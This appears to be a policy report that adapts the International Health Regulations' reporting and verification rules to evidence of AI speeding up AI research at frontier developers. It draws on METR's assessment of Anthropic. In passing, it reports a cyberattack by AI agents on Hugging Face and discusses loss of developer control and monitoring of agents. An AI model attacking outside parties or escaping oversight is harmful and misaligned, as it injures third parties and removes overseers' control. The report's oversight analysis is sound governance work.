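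Malani and Laxminarayan also find that better tests can reduce reporting. If everyone knows that a positive result is reliable, trading partners will respond to it more harshly and worry less about countries that report nothing. Both changes make silence more attractive. A government that does not plan to report also has less reason to pay for surveillance, so it may never find the outbreak. The researchers present this as a possible effect, not a necessary one, and note that fewer false positives would spare countries from restrictions over outbreaks that never happened.

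One proposed remedy is for the WHO to audit countries' surveillance and show trading partners which countries are at low risk. Safe countries would ask for an audit so that others would relax their restrictions, and countries that refused would look more suspicious. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, an article in the magazine Resources, suggests making restrictions proportional to the size of the outbreak when the country reports it. A country that reported ten cases would then lose less than one that waited until it had a thousand. But a government under pressure from frightened voters might not keep to such a scale, as India's experience suggests.

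### Whether incentives change what governments report

The best test of these ideas comes from meningitis in Africa. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied two changes that affected 54 countries. In 1988, after an outbreak during the hajj, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common. This gave governments a reason not to report cases. In 1996, an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their cases had passed an epidemic threshold, which gave them a reason to report.

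Reporting changed as the researchers expected. After the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once the vaccine scheme began, it rose by about 6 points a year relative to the same trend. Measles reporting did not change in a similar way, so a general decline and recovery in African health statistics probably does not explain the pattern. The fall was steepest in countries outside the "meningitis belt", where claiming to have no cases was more believable. This fits the idea that governments conceal more when they are less likely to be caught.

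The evidence on vaccines is stronger than the evidence on the Saudi rule. When the researchers compared meningitis directly with measles, the fall after 1988 became smaller and statistically weaker, while the rise after 1996 remained clear. The WHO introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine scheme, which probably explains part of the rise. The researchers warn that a study like this cannot prove cause and effect.

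*Concealing Disease*, an analysis of how quickly countries reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, also found evidence that some were unwilling to report them. But many delays have more ordinary causes. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 trained outbreak investigators. Half said staff shortages had a high impact on reporting, while 36% said the same of fear of economic damage. Another 43% said economic fears had some impact.

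The survey also shows that people at several levels of government can delay or withhold a report. Some 43% of respondents said that staff's fear of punishment or blame had a high impact. One interviewee described a town that did not want to declare a cholera outbreak because it depended on tourists. Another said that his team would confirm an outbreak and respond to it before writing to the WHO one or two weeks later. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for the region. But their answers suggest that a national government willing to report an outbreak may never hear of it, because a mayor or hospital director has already weighed the same consequences and decided not to report it.

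### What this means for confidentiality

The simple model can include the WHO's promise of confidentiality. Let q be the probability that other governments learn of the outbreak after a confidential report, through either a leak or a release by the WHO. The expected loss from reporting is then qL instead of L.

In the starting case, a government with a 20% chance of being caught would not report publicly, but it would report confidentially if it thought q was below 0.46. Confidentiality can therefore change the decision even when the government expects a substantial risk of release, as long as it believes that the WHO will usually keep the information to itself.

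Confidentiality should help most with small or puzzling outbreaks that may never meet a release condition. It should matter less when a disease is likely to spread abroad, because other governments will probably find out whether or not the country reports. It also does little for an official who fears a superior at home.

In the model, the WHO might receive fewer reports if it released information more freely. If it could share a notification whenever it thought other governments needed to know, as the United States proposed in 2022, governments would expect q to be close to 1. As in the starting case, a government would then report only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 0.62. Better monitoring of unofficial sources could make up for this by raising that chance, but probably not in countries where the press is controlled and doctors are afraid to speak.

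There is little direct evidence for any of these predictions about confidentiality. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared the dates of reports on the mailing list ProMED with the dates of the WHO's own reports and found that the gap narrowed with the adoption of the IHR in 2005. But the new rules made many changes besides those to confidentiality, any of which could explain the improvement. According to the study, the gap had also already fallen sharply in 2003, which may have distorted the results.

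The meningitis study gives some indirect support, because reporting seems to have fallen when other countries could use the figures against travellers. But it did not compare public reports with confidential ones. A proper test would require data on when each government first learned of an outbreak, when it told the WHO, and how likely it thought the report was to become public. The WHO already has the notification dates and could publish the delays without naming countries. It would be harder to find out what governments had expected, and hardest to count the outbreaks they never reported.

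## Who holds evidence of AI acceleration now

AI companies hold most of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. They publish some of it, show some to outside reviewers in confidence and report a little to governments. No international body has both the data to judge the speed-up and the authority to warn countries about it.

### What the developers publish

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced an index of AI-led research in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside figures on how the company oversees its AI agents and divides its computing power. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it does the whole task with no human involved. At AL4, the "leads" level,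 AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic calculated these shares from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that the field has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

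The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with the remaining 74%, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. In practice Claude also helps with the other tasks, but the index doesn't measure how much.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As evidence, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at market prices.

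An agent's workday may produce much less or much more than a person's. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power may run short.

Independent tests used to give outsiders a rough check on such claims. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. By June 2026 its tasks had become too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR considers longer estimates unreliable. A much stronger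 model might get the same "at least 16 hours", and a real acceleration could go unnoticed. AI systems also saturated CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, fifteen months after scoring about 20% in 2024.

Better tests would solve only part of the problem, because they measure what a model can do. A model that can do research isn't necessarily speeding up its developer's research, and as Anthropic points out, finding out whether it is takes evidence from inside the companies.

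### METR's estimate of the speed-up

Anthropic let METR see some of that evidence between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about eleven weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one year.

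METR's overall judgement was similar but less precise. It thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

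The estimate may be too high, because the benchmarks cover tasks whose results are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They had answered with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

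The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In September the company had still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. By early November it warned in its draft share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced in an amended version that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged there that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the safety document's judgment concerns a single model, while the announcement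 concerns the whole company.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from her own reading of the report and the policy, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

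Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as AI's contribution. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of a doubling. With METR's upper figure of 3 times, AI's contribution would be well over a doubling. Health officials disagreed about hypothetical outbreaks even when they used the same flowchart, and the measurements of AI acceleration are at least as uncertain.

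Anthropic disclosed its decision in a prospectus because it was about to sell shares to the public. A developer with no such plans would not have had to file one.

### What only the developer sees

Public evidence also lags behind private evidence, because companies use new models internally before they release them. METR's estimate included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own published estimate, which lacked the latest of this data, had been 1.7 times. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) A government that relied on released models might therefore have seen no acceleration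 to worry about.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

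The second reason has no close parallel in most outbreak reports. A description of how AI sped up research at one laboratory could help another speed up its own, whereas a health ministry's report of a pneumonia cluster does not help neighbouring countries produce one. This is a good argument for keeping the methods confidential, but a much weaker one for withholding the size of the speed-up, which Anthropic let METR publish.

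METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what they are being asked to take on trust. The WHO gave no such notice of the gaps in China's data in January 2020.

They also have some reason to want outside reviewers. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That report relied partly on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions,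 and it left out the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of the work.

METR's November assessment covers only Anthropic. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. That is still largely true of the industry as a whole, although OpenAI has published its own measurements.

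### Who receives evidence in confidence

Several bodies already receive confidential information from AI developers, but only METR is known to have received detailed evidence about the pace of research.

| Recipient | What it receives | Is AI research speed-up covered? | Whom it may tell | May it warn other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institutes (UK and US) | Models that developers agree to let them test | Only indirectly, through tests of what a model can do | Their own governments, and others within the terms agreed with developers | They can share findings, but have no formal power to raise an alarm |
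| METR | Internal data, private risk reports and staff interviews | Yes, at Anthropic | The public, after the developer's redactions | Only by publishing |
| EU AI Office | Safety frameworks, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | Only as part of another risk | EU and national authorities, under confidentiality rules | It can exchange information with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement |
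| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from a developer's internal use of its models | Only if the developer treats it as a catastrophic risk | The governor, legislature, federal government and state agencies | The law names no foreign government |

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute comes closest to a public health laboratory. It is a government body set up to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 leading systems, in fields including cyber attacks, chemistry and biology. Testing finished models helps the institute understand these risks, but it could not learn from those tests how much the developer's work had sped up.

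Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, compare the British institute's budget of almost $90 million with the $15 million of CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing agency. The better-funded institute has far fewer domestic models to test, since American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

Lee and Hedlin also note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no reporting deadlines and doesn't require companies to tell a regulator. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways for companies to report incidents. It is not a regulator, so other authorities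 would have to make its recommendations binding.

The European Union has gone further by placing binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models under its AI Act. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Code deals with four catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; sophisticated cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must report some incidents within days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies some of the reassurance that confidentiality is meant to give governments under the IHR.

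Acceleration is not one of the four risks, but the Code does ask developers to estimate when they might build models that exceed their highest existing risk tier, so that authorities can plan ahead. A developer whose research had doubled in pace should move that date earlier. An official might notice the change and ask why, but would still be inferring the acceleration from a forecast.

California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. More relevant to acceleration, large developers must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers use their models internally for AI research, so a summary could mention that this research has sped up, but the law doesn't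 require developers to measure it. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must register certain models and pass security assessments before release. Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese rules mainly addressed harmful content and security rather than catastrophic risks. The government has broad authority over the country's technology companies and could probably demand internal research data. But according to Lee and Hedlin, it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no specialised central body like CAISSI.

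Unlike all of these, METR needs the developer's permission both to see the evidence and to publish it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. It also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. These contacts would help it explain a warning to officials, but they don't entitle it to hand over a company's confidential data.

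### What governments have agreed between them

The United States and China announced in September 2026 that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

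On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as one the two countries were still setting up. According to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an account of his speech by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, he said each side would use it to promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) adds that he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release.

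Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in China. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

The channel might carry a warning about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. It is less suited to a warning about acceleration, because a laboratory that doubles its pace over a year has not had an incident. Each government would also be telling its main rival that its own companies were pulling ahead or had a problem. Governments can share only what they know, and Lee and Hedlin argue that companies in both countries don't yet give their governments the information such a channel would need. The channel also excludes other countries, including those where these companies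 do no research but acceleration would still affect the economy.

More countries take part in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in November 2024. Its ten founding members include the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes how members work together to test leading models and evaluate their safety. Members can compare methods and results, which should make their tests more consistent, but the network has no right to demand data from developers and no equivalent of the WHO Director-General to raise an alarm.

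The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss policy. The panel's job is to assess existing research, so it can do little with evidence that companies have not published. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

Developers may soon give more outsiders access. In September Anthropic said it planned to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match this commitment. McCandlish says the scheme is separate from METR's assessment, which began earlier.

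Permanent evaluators could notice a change within weeks, whereas METR had to reconstruct a year of progress from records and interviews. Their usefulness to other countries would depend on the terms of their access, especially whom they may tell and whether the company can edit what they write. Under the terms METR accepted, the evaluators could tell the public roughly how fast progress had become but might have to leave out most of the evidence.

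## Notification and verification rules for AI acceleration evidence

No treaty specifies when an AI developer or its government must inform other countries that AI is speeding up AI research. This report proposes its own rules, adapted from the intake rules of the International Health Regulations (IHR). They assume that a holding body receives the evidence in confidence and that each country has a national office, similar to a National IHR Focal Point, that passes on developers' reports.

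### A version of Annex 2 for AI research

Under Annex 2, governments must always notify the WHO of a few diseases and must put other events through four questions. An AI version could also begin with a short always-notify list:

- For three months, AI's contribution alone has at least doubled the pace of a developer's progress compared with a fixed earlier period.
- An AI system has designed and trained a successor without people making the main research decisions.
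- A developer has concluded that it has crossed a threshold for AI-assisted research in its own safety policy.

The item about a developer's own conclusion is the easiest to apply, because internal records would show whether the developer had reached one. But a developer could avoid it by weakening its policy or delaying the decision. The item about the doubling is harder to apply because nobody can observe AI's contribution directly.

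Any other speed-up would go through four questions, and two yes answers would require a notification.

| Question | Grounds for answering yes |
|---|---|
| Is the speed-up large? | Progress is at least 1.5 times as fast as in the fixed earlier period. The developer expects to reach a dangerous capability at least six months sooner than it last forecast. AI produces work faster than staff can check it. |
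| Is it unusual or unexpected? | It exceeds what independent forecasters predicted. Extra computing power and staff do not explain it. |
| Could it spread? | Other developers could copy the method. Someone could steal the model. Developers in other countries report similar gains. |
| Could it provoke a harmful reaction? | Rivals might cut safety testing to keep up. Governments might restrict trade in chips or access to models. Foreign officials or journalists have asked about it. |

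The figures of 1.5 times and six months are deliberately low, because false alarms would do less harm than missed cases as long as the reports stayed confidential.

The deadlines need more changes. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and bases the proposal on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. That is reasonable for a cyber attack, but METR needed about eleven weeks of access to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A workable schedule for acceleration might be:

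1. Large developers measure their pace every month by a fixed method, and report the results every quarter even if nothing has changed.
2. When an internal estimate first meets the test, the developer has 14 days to check it.
3. The developer then has 24 hours to notify the national office, whether or not it has finished checking.
4. The national office has 48 hours to forward the report unchanged, with comments if it wishes.

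The whole process takes at most 17 days. In that time, a developer working at twice the old pace would make about as much progress as it used to make in 34 days. The 14 days start when the first estimate is made, not when management accepts it, so a slow internal review could not extend the deadline as it can under the IHR. A developer might avoid the deadline by making no estimates, so the monthly measurement has to be compulsory.

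Ortega also suggests a way to catch warning signs that nobody listed in advance. Before releasing a system, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no national security risk. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident. Ortega proposes this for released systems but notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too. For example, a developer might claim that slow experiments prevent AI from greatly speeding up its research. It would then have to report evidence that this was no longer true. The method depends on precise claims, and a developer that wanted to report little would write vague ones.

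### METR's October estimate as a test case

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, with about 80% of the increase due to AI, implies that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Applying the same 80% to METR's confidence interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4. The central figure is too low for the always-notify list, but the top of the range is high enough. The range is also too narrow, because it treats the very uncertain 80% as exact.

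The result is clearer when the four questions are applied. The speed-up is probably large, since 1.9 is well above 1.5, but METR's broader judgement was that the figure could be as low as 1.3, and its comparison period may have been unusually slow. It is also debatable whether AI produces work faster than staff can check it. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and automated monitoring passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. This suggests that people see very little of the agents' work, but the monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so the figures do not show how carefully staff check research results.

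Whether the speed-up was unexpected depends on whose expectations count. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But about six weeks before METR's report, the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The proposed test uses independent forecasts so that a developer cannot make a result "expected" by publishing its own estimate first.

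Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because the evidence might show other developers how to go faster, which is also a reason to answer yes on spread. A harmful reaction is harder to predict, and an official could reasonably answer either way. The developer would still have to notify, because yes answers on spread and on either size or surprise are enough to require it.

With a threshold of 1.5 and a second yes on spread, Anthropic would probably have had to notify the holding body months earlier, in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it also gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible.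 METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Under a rule that applied only from 2, Anthropic could honestly have stayed silent.

The choice of measure can matter more than the threshold, because a developer free to choose its measure could get almost any answer it wanted. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* roughly estimates that AI had sped up Anthropic's research labour by about 1.55 times, far below the fourfold gain in its title and the twelvefold gain that staff later reported in METR's polls.

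*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes tracking several measures because benchmarks may not reflect how companies use AI. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than staff. An accountant could check that share without judging anyone's productivity. But the share would also rise if chips became more expensive, so a rise could support a claim of acceleration but not prove it.

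### Why incident rules miss acceleration

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a test for AI incidents that draws partly on the IHR. It has eight criteria:

1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. The incident falls within the rules' scope, which may exclude military uses.
3. It is serious enough in kind to escalate immediately, such as AI help with a biological weapon, the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control.
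4. It shares a cause with earlier incidents, in which case officials assess them together.
5. It has caused severe harm of a recognised type.
6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere.

Officials work through the criteria in order and then escalate the incident for international coordination, issue an alert or discard it. The researchers applied the test to ten cases:

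| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage, mass production of non-consensual deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and an agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role, military targeting systems, and a developer's alleged failure to report a violent user |

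The test worked reliably when a severe incident began at a clear moment and AI's role was easy to identify. It worked less well for deepfakes and psychological harm, where each image or conversation did limited damage. Both cases reached "escalate" only when the researchers assessed many small harms together. Even then, neither met the required severity on the published scale in any single category of harm, so the result depended on the assessors' judgement. The researchers chose the cases and applied their own test, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

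METR's finding about Anthropic would probably be discarded, because acceleration isn't on the list for immediate escalation and had caused no recognised harm or near miss. A government could adopt all eight criteria and still not learn of a doubling in the pace of research.

Gomez and colleagues would escalate an event before it causes harm if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the risk and the resulting harm. Acceleration meets the third condition because the developer sees the research while the effects may appear elsewhere. It may also leave little time to intervene. The likelihood of severe harm is much more disputed, since faster research could advance medicine or AI safety as well as dangerous capabilities. This uncertainty is a good reason for the always-notify list to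 require only a confidential report, with no automatic restrictions on the developer.

### A trigger based on change

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for harm that continues across a large population without a clear beginning or end. Their example is psychological harm from chatbots, which is always present somewhere and always crosses borders. If a rule's only test is whether such harm exists, officials will either have to escalate every day or decide to ignore it and never escalate.

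Acceleration resembles a standing condition because it builds up gradually and no single day marks its start. The answer to the question about spread would also almost always be yes, since other developers could copy almost any research method. In practice, a developer would then have to notify if it answered yes to just one other question. But the researchers use "standing condition" to mean harm that people already suffer, and faster research need not harm anyone.

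One proposed method comes from finance. Banks compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance, so the trigger is an abnormal change. Similarly, a developer could notify the holding body when its pace of AI development first met the test, and again each time the pace rose by another 25%.

The rule has to compare each result with a fixed starting point or with the last notified level. Suppose a developer's pace rises by 5% a month. A rule triggered by a 25% jump within one month would never apply, although the pace would double in about 15 months. Under the proposed rule, the developer would notify in the ninth month, when its pace reached 1.5 times the starting level, and again about every five months after that. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, the notifications would stop, but the quarterly reports would still show the higher level.

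A change-based rule can work without a clear event, but it needs better measurements than now exist. The top of METR's confidence interval is nearly twice the bottom, so an apparent rise of 25% could be measurement error. Using the same method each month would help, because an unusually slow comparison period would inflate every estimate by the same proportion. It would not help once the tests became too easy. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

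### What the phase model of AI incidents adds

Public health officials often have to judge the course of an epidemic from incomplete counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt this practice by placing each type of AI incident in one of six phases:

1. no evidenced occurrence
2. rare occurrence
3. rapid expansion, unmitigated
4. endemic and unmitigated
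5. endemic and mitigated
6. rare and mitigated

The researchers tested the model on driverless cars in California, where companies must report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. They compared these records with a public database of AI incidents based on media reports. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated (0.12). When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Media reports therefore gave almost no indication of what the compulsory records showed, even though car crashes happen in public. They would probably be even less informative about research inside a company, which outsiders can't see.

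The study also divides collisions by miles driven, because more crashes may mean only that more driverless cars are on the road. For AI research, the equivalent denominators are computing power and staff. If a developer's progress doubles because it has twice as many chips, AI has not necessarily made it faster. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which rules out one explanation other than AI.

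Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, informed by statistics. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they interpreted the media reports themselves when they already had the official records. A blind test with an outside panel would be more convincing.

The first phase would be useful to a holding body because its name does not imply that nothing has happened. A developer that had never measured the pace of its research would belong there. The later phases don't fit acceleration well, because there are no separate incidents to count and nobody has agreed what mitigating faster research would mean.

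### Verification without visible cases

Doctors, relatives and neighbouring countries can notice the patients in an outbreak, but outsiders have to infer an AI research speed-up from less direct signs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers benchmark results, company revenue and the price of computing power. Each could change for reasons other than a research speed-up. For instance, a developer might do unusually well on a benchmark because it spent more on training, and its revenue might grow because it took customers from a rival. CSET warns that extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

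OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers a 2026 cyberattack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. This incident was more like an outbreak because it had an outside victim. The table compares when people learned of the attack and when they learned of Anthropic's acceleration.

| Stage | Attack on Hugging Face | Acceleration at Anthropic |
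|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | Gradually, from about October 2025 |
| What the public heard first | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. | Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below a factor of 2. |
| What the developer found | On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. | In August, Anthropic privately thought a factor above 2 was plausible. It announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold. |
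| When METR published its findings | 26 August | 5 November |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack three days after it ended, without having to wait for OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days later. An independent account came about six weeks after the attack ended, whereas METR's account of the acceleration came about a year after the faster progress began.

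The IHR's rule that only the affected government can verify an event would work badly here. An AI developer's government may have no data of its own, so it would simply pass the question to the company and return the company's answer. The holding body would need an outside evaluator to check the records:

1. The holding body sends a verification request to the developer and its national office, and both acknowledge it within 24 hours.
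2. Within 14 days, the developer shows the evaluator its benchmark scores for all models, including unreleased ones, the dates when training finished, the computing power it used and its calculation of AI's contribution.
3. The evaluator repeats the calculation and tells the holding body whether it can confirm the result, reject it or reach no conclusion. The developer may correct facts but not edit the finding.

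The evaluator would need to report only the size of the speed-up and how certain the estimate was, not the research methods. But an evaluator with access to the evidence may still be unable to reach a clear conclusion. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

The body that holds the notifications would also have to watch for exaggeration. A government rarely gains by inventing an outbreak, but a company might overstate how much AI speeds up its research to impress investors, or understate it to avoid regulation. The body should therefore also check reports that seem to go against a developer's interest.

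### Why a developer would report

The incentives that discourage governments from reporting outbreaks would be stronger for AI developers. A developer that reports acceleration gets no help comparable to the foreign doctors and vaccines a government can receive, and it may face new regulation or pressure to slow down. It is also less likely to get caught if it stays silent.

Higher fines alone would therefore do little, but outside checks would make them more effective. Confidentiality would make reporting less risky for developers, as would a promise not to restrict them merely for notifying. The body that holds the reports could also offer something useful in return, such as anonymised figures on how fast other developers are progressing. A company worried about a rival's secret progress might value those figures, though they would be hard to anonymise with only a few leading developers.

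The developer's government might welcome a national company's lead and not want rivals to know about it. The proposed rule that the national office must forward reports unchanged within 48 hours limits the government's ability to delay or soften them, but a government determined to keep the lead secret could still order the company to say nothing. The WHO has the same problem when a health ministry silences its doctors.

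### Substitutes for doctors and journalists

Employees are the nearest equivalent to the doctors who warn the WHO unofficially. They may see a speed-up months before the public does, but the polls at Anthropic suggest that their impressions of its size are unreliable. An employee could provide stronger evidence by reporting that managers had received an estimate above the threshold and not passed it on. The holding body could then ask for that specific document.

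Such a tip could also reveal who sent it, because only a few people may have seen the estimate. The AI rules should therefore reverse the IHR's default and keep sources confidential unless they agree to disclosure. The holding body still could not stop a company from dismissing an employee it suspected of sending the tip, so employees would need protection under their own country's law.

The evaluators Anthropic plans to embed would depend less on individual courage. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they will be able to watch models develop during training, but that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it. The most important standard for a holding body would be the evaluators' right to report to it directly, without the company's permission.

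Paying evaluators is another difficulty. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly at first, though it thinks pooled or government money should replace this in the long term. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The holding body could reduce both problems by choosing the evaluators itself, paying them from a common fund, and rotating them between companies.

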